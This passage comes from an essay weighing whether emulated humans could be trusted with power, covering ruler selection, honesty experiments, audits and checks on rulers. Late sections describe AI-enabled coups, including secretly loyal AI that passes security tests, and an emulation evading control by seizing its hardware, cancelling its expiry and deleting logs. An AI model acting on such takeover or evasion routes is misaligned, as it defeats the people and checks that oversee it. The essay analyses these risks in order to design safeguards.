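No study put people in a position close to the one that worries critics of emulation. The students led at most three people, and in the second experiment the largest prize was worth about $3 a round. The politicians held office under law, for limited terms, alongside rivals who wanted to replace them. They had also all chosen to run, so someone who took power reluctantly might respond differently. The research can suggest in which direction power tends to change behaviour, but not how much it would change the behaviour of someone who controlled a whole society. The trend cannot simply be extended, because antisocial choices in the game doubled from 39 percent among the weakest leaders to 78 percent among the strongest, and another doubling would exceed 100 percent.

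The effect might be smaller in a ruler than in these students. Taking a few dollars from a stranger in a game is a minor wrong, and the experimenters had listed it as a permitted choice. Most people would find it much harder to starve a city. A ruler who already has everything money can buy also has less reason to steal. But the effect might equally be larger, because a ruler has years to get used to small abuses, and subordinates who depend on her favour may stop telling her about the harm she does.

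For a copy of someone with a good record in ordinary life, the most useful evidence is the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues. A good ordinary record resembles the record of a leader who had one follower and never broke the rule. Chance decided which leaders received more power, so the two groups should have been alike. Only 19.4 percent of the more powerful group kept to the rule, so at most about that share of people would have kept to it in both positions. Among leaders with a clean record in the weaker position, then, the share who would also have stayed clean in the stronger one is at most

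19.4 ÷ 46.8 ≈ 41 percent

The groups were small, so the true limit could be anywhere from about 25 to 70 percent, and it applies only to this game. The result is still a warning to selectors, because two extra followers and a bigger prize were enough to make a clean record a poor guide to later behaviour. A copy in office would gain far more than that.

Emulation would allow a better experiment than any of these, because two copies started from the same saved state would be more closely matched than any pair of human volunteers could be. Researchers could give one copy authority over others and later take it away. If that copy then behaved like its twin again, power had probably only given it the opportunity to behave differently. If it kept treating people worse after losing its authority, power had changed it.

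## How societies have chosen people to hold power

Before anyone could run that experiment, somebody would have to decide whose brain to scan. Societies have faced a similar decision whenever they chose a person for a powerful office, and they have made it in very different ways.

### Educating a ruler

Plato set out an ambitious plan for choosing rulers in the *Republic*, written in Athens in the fourth century BC. In his imagined city, teachers watch children and test whether they keep their convictions under fear, pain, pleasure and deception. The best of them study mathematics from 20 to 30 and philosophical argument from 30 to 35, then spend 15 years in military commands and junior offices. Those who have done well at every stage become rulers at 50. The rulers own no private property, and Plato prefers people who would rather not rule.

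In 367 BC Dion, a nobleman in the Greek city of Syracuse, invited Plato to teach Dionysius II, who had just inherited power there at about 30. Within about four months, Dionysius accused Dion of plotting and exiled him. Plato went home, returned in 361, and failed again. Dion then took the city by force, allowed his supporters to kill a political rival, and died in 354 when one of his own companions had him murdered. Much of this story comes from a letter that Plato may not have written.

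Plato's failure to teach an adult who already held power is weak evidence about a programme that starts in childhood. But the ruler, who most needed the lessons, was also free to dismiss his teacher. The Roman poet Juvenal later asked who would guard the guards. He was joking about husbands who hire men to watch their wives, but people have since applied the question to rulers. In Plato's city, older guardians select and train the younger ones, so every later generation would inherit any mistake the founders made about virtue. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could complete the 30 years of training in 11 days, but someone would still have to set the standard for passing.

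### Adopting a proven adult

From AD 96 to 180, five Roman emperors in a row governed well by the standards of their time. Each of the first four, Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian and Antoninus Pius, adopted the man who succeeded him. Adoption could give an emperor years to observe his heir. Antoninus adopted Marcus Aurelius at 16 and worked beside him for 23 years before Marcus took over.

Marcus, however, had a living son, Commodus, and made him co-emperor at 15. Commodus ruled alone from the age of 18. Despite excellent tutors, he left the government to favourites, executed senators, fought as a gladiator and renamed Rome after himself. Conspirators had him strangled on the last day of 192, and civil war followed.

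Rome's adopted emperors are weak evidence that choosing rulers on merit works better than inheritance. Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian and Antoninus Pius had no surviving sons to promote, and merit was not always their reason for choosing an heir. Nerva adopted Trajan, who commanded an army in Germany, soon after Nerva's own guards had mutinied. Adoption had also brought Nero to power. In January AD 69 the emperor Galba adopted a respected young aristocrat named Piso, and soldiers killed them both five days later.

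Marcus Aurelius judged most things well, but he chose his son as his successor, and the choice was disastrous. A copy of Marcus would not have needed a successor, but it would still have had to appoint governors and generals, and it might have favoured his son for those posts too.

### Mixing votes with a lottery

Venice used lotteries to make it harder for anyone to control the choice of its doge, the head of state. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the oligarchs of the Great Council followed a ten-round procedure, which Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) analyse in *Electing the Doge of Venice*. No group chosen in these rounds could contain two members of one family.

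| Round | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole electorate, 480 men in 1268 | Draw lots to leave 30 |
| 2 | Those 30 | Draw lots to leave 9 |
| 3 | Those 9 | Elect 40, each with at least 7 approvals |
| 4 | Those 40 | Draw lots to leave 12 |
| 5 | Those 12 | Elect 25, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 6 | Those 25 | Draw lots to leave 9 |
| 7 | Those 9 | Elect 45, each with at least 7 approvals |
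| 8 | Those 45 | Draw lots to leave 11 |
| 9 | Those 11 | Elect 41, each with at least 9 approvals |
| 10 | Those 41 | Elect the doge with at least 25 approvals |

A briber could not know in advance who would sit among the final 41. To see what else the procedure did, Mowbray and Gollmann suppose that two factions back rival candidates and nobody changes sides. The nine men in round three then matter most. A reasonably large faction with seven of those nine seats can pack the next group with its own members and is certain to win. With six seats its chance is 80 percent, with five 61 percent, with four 39 percent, and with three 20 percent. With two or fewer it cannot win. So

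chance of winning = sum over i of (chance of holding i of the nine seats) × (chance of winning with i seats)

A faction with 30 percent of a large electorate wins about 19 percent of the time, and one with 40 percent wins about a third of the time. Neither would have any chance in a simple majority vote.

The same formula shows how the lottery affects the procedure's resistance to bribery. A briber would need about 77 percent of the voters on his side to have a 90 percent chance of installing his candidate, compared with just over half in a majority vote. But if he controlled only a quarter of them, he would still have about a 12 percent chance, whereas he would have none in a majority vote.

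People could still manipulate the election of Venice's doge. In 1423 Francesco Foscari received approvals from 17 of the 41 electors in the ninth ballot of the final round and 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted so that other electors would turn to Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him. He served for 34 years, longer than any other doge. Mowbray and Gollmann also point out a weakness in the drawing of lots. From 1328, an official chose the first boy he saw after praying at St Mark's Basilica to draw them. A faction could have trained a boy and sent him past at the right moment.

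A Venetian doge came from the same family as his predecessor only twice in 75 elections, and both times the two men were brothers. The system was still far from open, since the 75 doges shared 44 surnames. Mowbray and Gollmann think the procedure may have contributed to the republic's long stability, and *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* suggests the same, because the procedure shared power more fairly between factions. But Venetian law also gave a doge little freedom to do harm, so nobody can tell how much of the stability came from choosing well. The lottery made it hard for one faction to control the choice, but it did not measure anyone's character.

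### Examining candidates

Chinese emperors chose many of their officials by written examination for about 1,300 years, until 1905. From the Song dynasty on, clerks covered the candidates' names and recopied their papers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. This made it harder for examiners to favour their friends, but it also meant they could judge candidates only on their essays.

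Yan Song and Yang Jisheng both passed the highest examination in Ming China, where they showed that they knew the Confucian texts on how an honest minister behaves. Yan passed in 1505 and became the most powerful minister in the 1540s. He won the emperor's favour partly by composing Daoist prayers, and he and his son grew rich by selling offices. Yang, who passed in 1547, sent the emperor a long list of Yan's crimes in 1553. The emperor imprisoned Yang and had him executed in 1555, while Yan stayed in power until 1562.

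### Letting the public choose

In December 1848 French voters elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte president with about 74 percent of the vote. They knew his uncle's name and his promises of order and prosperity. They could also have known that he had tried to seize power in 1836 and in 1840, when a court sentenced him to life in prison. As president he swore to uphold a constitution that barred him from a second consecutive term. When parliament refused to change that rule, he used the army to dissolve parliament in 1851, and he became emperor a year later.

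Voters can observe a candidate's public record, speeches and allies, but not what the candidate says in private or would do once nobody could remove him. In this case, though, the best evidence was public, and most voters either did not know it or did not mind. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people are too quick to think their political opponents wicked and tend to overlook misdeeds on their own side. They also suggest that some voters may want a somewhat ruthless leader. Publishing an emulation's test results would help only if voters cared more about the results than about which side the emulation was on.

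### Vetting the people who handle nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s the United States has vetted people who work with its nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, describes a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview, followed by monitoring at work. His figures count people the programme removed after certifying them, so they do not show how many applicants it rejected.

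| Year | People in the programme | Removed that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Abrams gives 66,503 removals for 1975 to 1990, although his yearly figures and his list of reasons both add up to 66,133. Drug abuse accounts for 30 percent of them, and another 20 percent were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable. Most of the rest were for legal trouble, poor attitude, alcohol abuse or negligence. Abrams credits the fall in removals mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981.

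The programme was best at catching problems that left evidence, such as a failed drug test or a court martial. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, two certified missile technicians committed murders within seven months of each other. One suffocated an elderly couple in July 1989, and a navy review of his records reportedly found no fault with the screening. The other shot two crewmates and a shop clerk in January 1990 and then killed himself. Investigators later learned that people knew he drank heavily and carried an unregistered gun, and that he had claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Abrams notes that the programme still used no standardised psychological tests.

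He concludes from the 1990 figures that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. That does not follow, because removals are counted per year. If numbers are steady,

unreliable people still at work ≈ removals per year × average years before detection

The answer is 1,900 if detection takes a year, 950 if it takes six months, and 5,700 if it takes three years. People who are never caught would add to these numbers.

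The programme now covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that control them, and nuclear material, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. It does not cover the president, who can order the weapons' use. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

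### Why choosers get it wrong

The most dangerous candidates have good reason to hide what they want. Althaus and Baumann note that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. A clever and patient person can keep up such an act for decades, so a long record of good behaviour does not rule out deception.

Even a sincere candidate may change when given far more power, as many leaders did in a money game that Bendahan and colleagues ran. Tacitus wrote that everyone would have thought the Roman emperor Galba capable of ruling if he had never ruled. Galba had governed provinces competently for years, but as emperor he refused to pay his guards the money promised in his name, and he was dead within seven months. A provincial governor has an emperor above him to settle disputes and supply soldiers, so governing a province well does not show that someone can rule without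 that support.

People choosing someone to hold power may also want something other than ability, such as loyalty. A dictator needs an able chief minister, but an able minister is better at judging when a plot against the dictator would succeed. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

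A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose a dictator is weak enough to overthrow one year in five. A minister who joins a plot gains G if the dictator is weak and loses L if he is strong. A mediocre minister cannot tell which is the case, so for him joining is worthwhile only if

0.2 × G > 0.8 × L, or G > 4 × L

An able minister can tell when the dictator is weak and will wait until then to join a plot against him, however large L is. The dictator may therefore be safer with a mediocre minister, and Egorov and Sonin find that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to choose one.

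A ruler who could fill his ministries with copies of himself might escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence. The copies would be as able as he was and would share most of his aims, though some might want his position. If they stayed loyal, his government would avoid the incompetence that has weakened many dictatorships. Loyalty could also affect who is copied first. A company that paid for the scan would have reason to prefer someone loyal to it, even if another candidate would treat the public better.

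### Who applies

Societies can usually choose only from the people who come forward. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them half a rupee per point. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest totals would average 147 points. About a third of the students reported totals that honest rolling would reach only about one time in a hundred.

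Students who reported above-median points in the game were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. To check whether the game predicted real misconduct, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses. Inspectors had recorded the nurses' attendance on surprise visits, and those with above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent. The nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery and success did not predict absence, perhaps because dishonest people also lie in surveys.

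Ability was unrelated to cheating among the students, so an examination that picked the cleverest applicants would leave the average honesty of officials about the same. The careers of Yan Song and Yang Jisheng are consistent with this.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen to guess the result of a die roll, watch the roll on a screen, and only then report their guess. Each student did this 40 times and earned money for each correct guess. An honest student is right one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

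estimated cheat rate = 6/5 × (correct guesses ÷ 40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheating rate of 40 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time on average, and the others 46 percent.

These results are compatible if people choose jobs for what they expect to get from them. Where officials can expect bribes, a government post is worth more to someone willing to take them. Danish officials also have serious opportunities for corruption, but they rarely take them. They earn less than they could in private firms, so people who care most about money tend to go elsewhere. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between jobs at different salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. But both experiments recorded only what students said they wanted,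 and two countries are too few to establish the cause.

Evidence from other occupations shows that the people who apply need not be the wrong ones. *Trust the Police?* (Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann, 2019) found that applicants to the German police were more trustworthy than non-applicants in a game where players could return money to a partner. Ambition can also be useful. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* reports that Zambian health workers attracted by career prospects were more skilled and ambitious than those attracted by "doing good", and delivered more services. But a health post gives an ambitious person little opportunity to seize or abuse power.

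An advertisement for someone to become the first powerful emulation would offer enormous influence and possibly an endless life. The Danish remedy of modest pay would not deter someone who wanted those. The people choosing could instead ask others to nominate candidates who had not applied. But nominees could refuse, so those who accepted might again be people who liked the idea of power.

### Screening out malevolent people

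People who cannot identify the best candidate for power can at least try to exclude the worst. Althaus and Baumann concentrate on the Dark Tetrad, a set of four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (which includes callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. They think it would be crucial to screen candidates for emulation, especially the first ones, because their emulations could shape the society that followed.

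Current psychopathy tests would be poor at screening candidates for power. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent candidate can lie. Researchers have also learned much of what they know about psychopathy from prisoners, so they know less about psychopaths who avoid getting caught. A widely used checklist gives points for impulsiveness as well as for cruelty and lack of guilt, so a cruel but self-controlled person scores lower than a cruel and reckless one. Althaus and Baumann think the self-controlled person is probably more dangerous.

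Some researchers want tests for malevolence that candidates cannot easily manipulate. Investigators could interview former colleagues, but a charming candidate may have fooled or bribed them. Brain scans might one day reveal that someone enjoys watching others suffer. To develop such a test, researchers would need to compare ordinary people with people they know to be malevolent, most of whom would be diagnosed patients or convicted criminals. Emulation would give researchers far more detailed measurements, but they would still lack examples of malevolent people who have succeeded without being identified.

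Any such test would miss some malevolent people and wrongly flag others, and a government could misuse it to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader social harms "fairly weak". They acknowledge that historians may notice signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great damage. Screening for cruelty also would not exclude a kind person with a harmful plan for everyone else's life.

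Still, an imperfect test could improve on an open contest for power. Althaus and Baumann note that a lottery or a hereditary monarchy gives office to people who are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, which may be better than a competition that favours the ruthless. Good screening could lower the risk further. According to *What is malevolence?*, even an average level of malevolence would be dangerous in people who controlled very advanced AI, and people in power are likely to be well above average.

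### One choice for every office

In the past, a society that chose a bad ruler could usually choose again when the ruler died. The 75 doges of Venice served for 6.85 years on average. If 5 percent of such choices were disastrous, Venice would have expected about four disastrous doges, who together would have ruled for about 26 years out of five centuries. At the same rate, a state that gave power to one permanent copy would have a 5 percent chance of a disaster that never ended, and would otherwise avoid disaster altogether.

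Choosing one person to copy could also fill every government post with that person's copies. Yang Jisheng could denounce Yan Song because the examinations had selected two very different men. In a government of copies, the minister, the accuser and the judge might all have the same temptations and the same reasons to excuse giving in to them.

The people choosing an emulated leader could examine the same mind as often as they liked. Each political party could test its own copy, started from the same saved state, and a lottery could pick the examiners after the scan, so nobody would know beforehand whom to bribe. If the examiners found a serious fault, they could reject the candidate before any copy held office.

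The usual method of scanning destroys the brain, however, so people would have to use the old methods to choose whom to scan. Scanning a hundred volunteers to find one good ruler would end a hundred biological lives. They could avoid this by scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died. Biographers could then study a candidate's whole life, read private letters, and interview people who were no longer afraid to talk. But the pool would include only people who had arranged to have their brains preserved, and anyone who hoped to rule after death would have had a lifetime to build a good record.

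## Which limits on power-holders have worked, and which a copy would escape

Every method of choosing rulers sometimes picks the wrong person, so societies have also tried to limit the harm a bad choice can do. James Madison gave the classic defence of this approach in *Federalist No. 51* in February 1788, when he was urging Americans to accept their proposed constitution. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and he assumed that the people running the new government would be ordinary and ambitious.

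Madison relied mainly on elections but thought they needed support. He wanted each branch of government to have enough power to resist the attacks it was likely to face from the others, and its officials to have a personal motive for using that power. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". For example, a judge who enjoys being important will defend the court against a president who tries to take over its work. Judges also need pay that the other branches cannot cut, or they are independent only in name.

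Madison argued that government needs limits because the people who run it are not angels, and a faithful copy of a person would be no better. Whether his limits would restrain the copy depends partly on how well they work on people and partly on how much they rely on human weaknesses that the copy would not have.

### Mayors who can run again

Brazil offers an unusually good test of whether elections restrain corruption. Mayors there may serve two terms in a row but not three. Since 2003 the federal government has picked towns by lottery and sent auditors to inspect their accounts and public works. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports for 476 towns. Fraud and theft took 5.5 percent of the audited money under mayors who could still run again, and 7.4 percent under mayors in their second term. After adjusting for other differences between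 the towns, they estimate that the prospect of re-election reduced losses by 27 percent.

The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won again, and with first-term mayors who had equal political experience. This makes it less likely that second-term mayors stole more simply because they were abler politicians or had had longer to learn how, though the researchers cannot rule out learning entirely. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first- and second-term mayors differed little, perhaps because the risk of exposure or prosecution restrained them whether or not they could run again.

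In the researchers' model, a corrupt mayor turns down an illicit gain today if keeping the job is worth more:

r ≤ δ × (μ + E)

Here r is today's gain, μ is what the mayor expects to steal next term, E is the pleasure of holding office, and δ is how much he values next term's rewards compared with today's. On this account, elections make a mayor behave honestly for a while even though he is still corrupt.

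Audits deter theft too. Some towns came up in the lottery more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), could compare towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the previously audited towns, and the researchers attribute 72 percent of that reduction to fear of legal penalties. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2006), Ferraz and Finan also found that publishing audits cut mayors' chances of re-election by about 20 percent, and by more in towns with a radio station.

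These gains are modest. In a sample of the later audit reports, about 30 percent of the money was missing, so an 8 percent reduction would still leave more than 27 percent missing. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment in Indonesian villages, where 24 percent of the reported spending on a project was missing. Even when villagers knew an audit was certain, this share fell by only 8 percentage points.

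### When a ruler dies

Unlike a mayor, a head of state has no national government above him. His effect on the economy is also harder to measure, because countries often change leaders when their economies are already changing. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death.

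After these deaths, growth rose or fell more than usual. The researchers estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, or 2.1 points among autocrats. They found a strong effect for autocrats without political parties, but no detectable effect in democracies or in autocracies with parties. This suggests that who rules matters less when other people can obstruct the ruler, even if those people are not democrats. The sample is small, though, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect in democracies.

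Jones and Olken also looked for evidence that power corrupts, as Lord Acton claimed. If rulers steadily got worse, growth should recover most after the death of someone who had ruled for decades. But how long a leader had ruled did not predict how growth changed after the death. This is only weak evidence against Acton, because a ruler can become crueller without harming the economy.

Growth is a narrow measure of what unchecked rulers do. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, report that dictatorships rule roughly 40 percent of the world's countries but have committed nearly 85 percent of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall. If their share of countries had been 40 percent throughout, that would be

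(85 ÷ 40) ÷ (15 ÷ 60) = 8.5

times as many per country as elsewhere. Poverty and civil war probably explain some of the difference.

It is much harder to say which leaders were good or bad for growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effect of each of 650 leaders and could distinguish only about 45 of those effects from zero. Assuming that all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each leader by average growth during their time in office. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a detectable effect, because autocrats' economies are more erratic. People ruled by an emulation might therefore be unable to tell from the economy whether it ruled well.

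For that reason it is valuable that human rulers die, whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose an autocrat one standard deviation below average turns growth of 2 percent a year into a decline of 0.1 percent, and rules for 50 years. Compared with what it would otherwise have been, income per person is then

(0.999 ÷ 1.02)^50 ≈ 35 percent

An emulation restored from backups could go on for another 50 years, and then another.

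But relying on death also has drawbacks. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how the deaths of European monarchs led to civil and international wars. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) compares 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. The last column of the table shows the share of monarchs deposed divided by the average reign.

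| Who comes next | Monarchs | Domestic opponents deposed | Average reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
| Whoever the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| The next brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

A ruler with no heir loses supporters as he ages, because he cannot promise that anyone will reward them after his death. If he names an adult heir, the heir has a reason to kill him. A young son is the safest choice, since he can wait to inherit. Kokkonen and Sundell found that inheritance by the eldest son made monarchs safer, even after allowing for the fact that states grew stronger as the practice spread. In a later book on 27 monarchies, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, they also linked the practice to fewer civil wars at successions.

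An emulated ruler could promise its supporters rewards indefinitely, so they would never need to look for a successor. Its heir could be its own saved state, which cannot plot while nobody is running it. The country might avoid wars of succession, but it would lose its most dependable way of removing a bad ruler, which is the ruler's death.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Most autocrats who lose power against their will lose it to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined 303 autocrats who left office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure. Insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

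Allies can restrain an autocrat only while they can threaten him. Svolik explains how a leader can start as first among equals and take power in small steps, while his allies remain unsure whether a rebellion would succeed. After enough of these steps, they can no longer stop him. Stalin reached that point and ruled until he had a stroke. Baturo and Olar (2026) describe another way autocrats protect themselves, which is to routinely dismiss officials and move them between posts.

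An emulated autocrat could put copies of himself in every important post and store backups in several countries. An assassin would then destroy only one running copy. Protesters would also be weaker. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after the army refused to keep using force against the crowds, and an army of his copies might have obeyed him. Of the 303 falls, perhaps only the 16 foreign interventions would have threatened such a ruler about as much as they threatened the human ones. His copies could still plot to replace him.

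*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about advanced AI. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from many people, who could refuse. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could seize power without that help. A head of state might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company might build systems that are secretly loyal to him and pass every security test. A few officials might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to out-plan and out-hack everyone who could stop them.

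The argument also applies to emulations, in one respect more strongly. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI not to take power for itself, since few people would be left to control it. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but he would probably trust copies of himself much more, and nobody would have to engineer their loyalty.

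Copies of other people would be less convenient for a plotter than copies of himself. If a soldier would refuse to fire on a crowd, ten thousand faithful copies of him would probably refuse too. But the plotter could privately test copies of many soldiers until he found one who obeyed, then make an army of copies of that one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable ones among several institutions, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. A comparable law for emulations could forbid leaders from staffing the army or the courts with their own copies. Inspectors could enforce it fairly easily, because copies of one brain would match in fine detail. They would find it much harder to detect that an approved copy of someone else, such as a general, was secretly devoted to the leader.

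### Attention and speed

Even an absolute ruler has to sleep. If he spent 16 hours a day watching a population of ten million, each person would get about two seconds of his attention a year. People under past dictatorships often kept some freedom because nobody had time to watch them. But if ten thousand copies of the ruler watched around the clock, each person would get

10,000 × 8,760 hours ÷ 10,000,000 = 8.76 hours a year

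The cost of hardware would prevent this at first, since each early emulation might need a large data centre to itself.

A copy that runs faster than a human brain would make it hard to meet Madison's requirement that defence match attack. If a court of biological judges takes one day to hear an urgent case, a copy running at 1,000 times human speed has 2.7 subjective years to prepare its next move. At five times human speed, it has five subjective days, which a determined court could probably cope with.

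Elections would also restrain a fast copy less. Suppose a reward loses 3 percent of its value for each subjective year the copy has to wait. For an election four years away, the δ in Ferraz and Finan's formula is then

- at human speed: 0.97^4 ≈ 0.89
- at five times human speed: 0.97^20 ≈ 0.54
- at 1,000 times human speed: 0.97^4000, which is practically zero

A very patient copy might still care about an election 4,000 subjective years away, but voters would be unwise to count on it.

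Lawmakers could set one speed limit for all emulations, or require any that held office to run at human speed. This would let courts and voters keep up, but it would not keep rival factions equal, because

total thinking = number of copies × speed

and a faction could run more copies instead. A limit on hardware would restrict both. It would have to be strict, because if one faction doubles its hardware every year and an equal rival takes 18 months, the faster-growing faction has four times as much after six years. It would also fail if, as Eckersley and Sandberg fear, clans could run copies on stolen computing power. And a country that obeyed such limits would give up much of the advantage of having emulations, while its enemies might not.

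### Terms, trials and audits for a copy

A term limit could bind an emulation more tightly than it has bound people. Louis-Napoleon escaped his by using the army, but engineers could make a copy's software stop on a fixed date, so nobody would have to arrest it. A person and all her copies would have to share one limit, much as they would share one vote under Dearnaley's scheme, or a president could hand over to a fresh copy of herself. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or years the copy had experienced.

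The Brazilian mayors show one drawback of a fixed end date. A copy that is certain to be stopped on a given day has no reason to care what voters will think after it. Avis and colleagues cite an estimate that term limits for American state governors leave voters 6 percent worse off, because voters lose more from weaker elections than they gain from preventing entrenchment. Entrenchment is a much greater danger with a ruler who never ages, so term limits on copies could easily do more good than harm. Officials could also store a copy at the end of its term instead of deleting it, audit its work, and then revive it for a reward or a trial.

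Punishment is harder to arrange, as Bostrom and Shulman warn. If a copy cares equally about all the copies of its original, and a court punishes only the guilty one, a crime that enriches the whole group is worthwhile when

gain > chance of conviction × penalty × share of copies punished

If courts had a one-in-five chance of convicting and punished only one copy out of a thousand, the penalty would have to be 5,000 times the gain to deter the crime. Courts could fine the whole group, but some members might have lived apart for decades and known nothing about the crime. A copy that cared mainly about itself would be easier to deter.

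Audits could improve the most. Brazil sends 10 to 15 auditors to a town for a week or two, and they have to work from receipts, site visits and complaints. The computers that ran an emulation could record every message it sent and every order it gave. Somebody would still have to read the records, and a fast copy could produce years of them in a day. If auditors check a random share a of its decisions, and k of those decisions are corrupt, their chance of finding at least one is

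1 − (1 − a)^k

Auditors who checked a random 5 percent of decisions would have a 92 percent chance of catching a copy that took 50 bribes, but only a 5 percent chance of spotting a single order to seize power. By the time they read that order, the copy might already be in charge of them. Requiring several people to approve certain orders before anyone could carry them out would be a better protection against a coup.

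Random checks are also harder to anticipate. Avis and colleagues describe research in Puerto Rico, where audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. Politicians there knew when to expect the audits, whereas Brazilian mayors cannot know when the lottery will pick their town. An emulation would probably be even better than a politician at predicting when audits will happen.

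### One emulation, copies of one person, or many people

These limits would work differently depending on who held the other offices.

| Design | What would restrain the emulations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation holds all power | Only people outside the government, and the hardware | A single flaw affects every decision |
| Copies of one person hold separate offices | Each copy's wish to protect its own office | They may all give in to the same temptation |
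| Emulations of many people hold separate offices | Separate offices, and different aims and loyalties | Deadlock, or a race for hardware |

Madison's scheme requires officials to have different jobs and to care about keeping them, but not to have different characters. Copies of one ambitious woman might therefore check one another to some extent. The copy who became a judge, for example, might resent interference from the copy who became president.

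Shulman's self-sacrificing copies would not provide this check. A selfless judge would have little personal interest in defending the court, and might help the president if their shared cause seemed to require it. It is hard for a government to choose copies for their selflessness and also rely on those copies' ambition to keep them in check. Shulman's joint inspection teams avoid the problem because each team includes copies of people chosen by rival states.

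For offices that are supposed to restrain one another, emulations of different people look like the better choice. They would not have to be especially virtuous, since the political parties that seem to have limited autocrats' effects on growth did not govern especially well. But rivalry can also be dangerous, as Europe's elected monarchs found. It would help to store the saved states of several different people in a fixed order of succession. Each stored successor would be as harmless as a ruler's own backup, but would give the country a real change of ruler.

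### Who controls the hardware

A copy that gained control of the machines could cancel its own expiry date and delete the logs. Madison argued that judges could not be independent if another branch controlled their pay. Similarly, an emulated judge could not be independent while running on computers that the president could switch off. Each branch would need its own machines, in buildings that the others could not enter.

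Biological humans could keep the final say over whether an emulation runs. Suppose nine people hold keys, and the emulation stops at the end of each week unless five of them renew its permission. It would then need active support to continue, and nobody would have to organise a revolt to stop it. If each keyholder has a probability p of siding with a bad emulation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least five do so is

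sum over i from 5 to 9 of (9 choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(9 − i)

If the emulation has an independent 10 percent chance of winning over each of the nine keyholders, its chance of winning over a majority is about one in 1,100. If its chance with each keyholder is 50 percent, its chance of winning over a majority is one in two. At 1,000 times human speed, it would also have 19 subjective years between renewals to study the keyholders.

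The keyholders would have a great deal of power. Any five of them could threaten to stop the emulation unless it did what they wanted, and the public might not know who was really governing. To limit this power, different institutions could each appoint some of the keyholders for short terms, and every renewal could be public. The keyholders would be no more virtuous than the emulation, but they would still grow old, need sleep, and depend on other people who could refuse to help them. So the older limits would still work on them, unless they too could appoint copies of themselves.

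## Whether a copied human is easier to trust than a trained AI

Keyholders and audits could restrain a trained AI as well as an emulation, and trained AI already exists. A society that can copy a person will probably have lived with powerful AI for years, so it will be able to compare the two. When Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity, the alternative was a machine nobody had built. People have since learned much about trained models, and some of it is reassuring.

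| | Copied human | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of values | Evolution, upbringing and one person's life | Human writing, then training that developers design |
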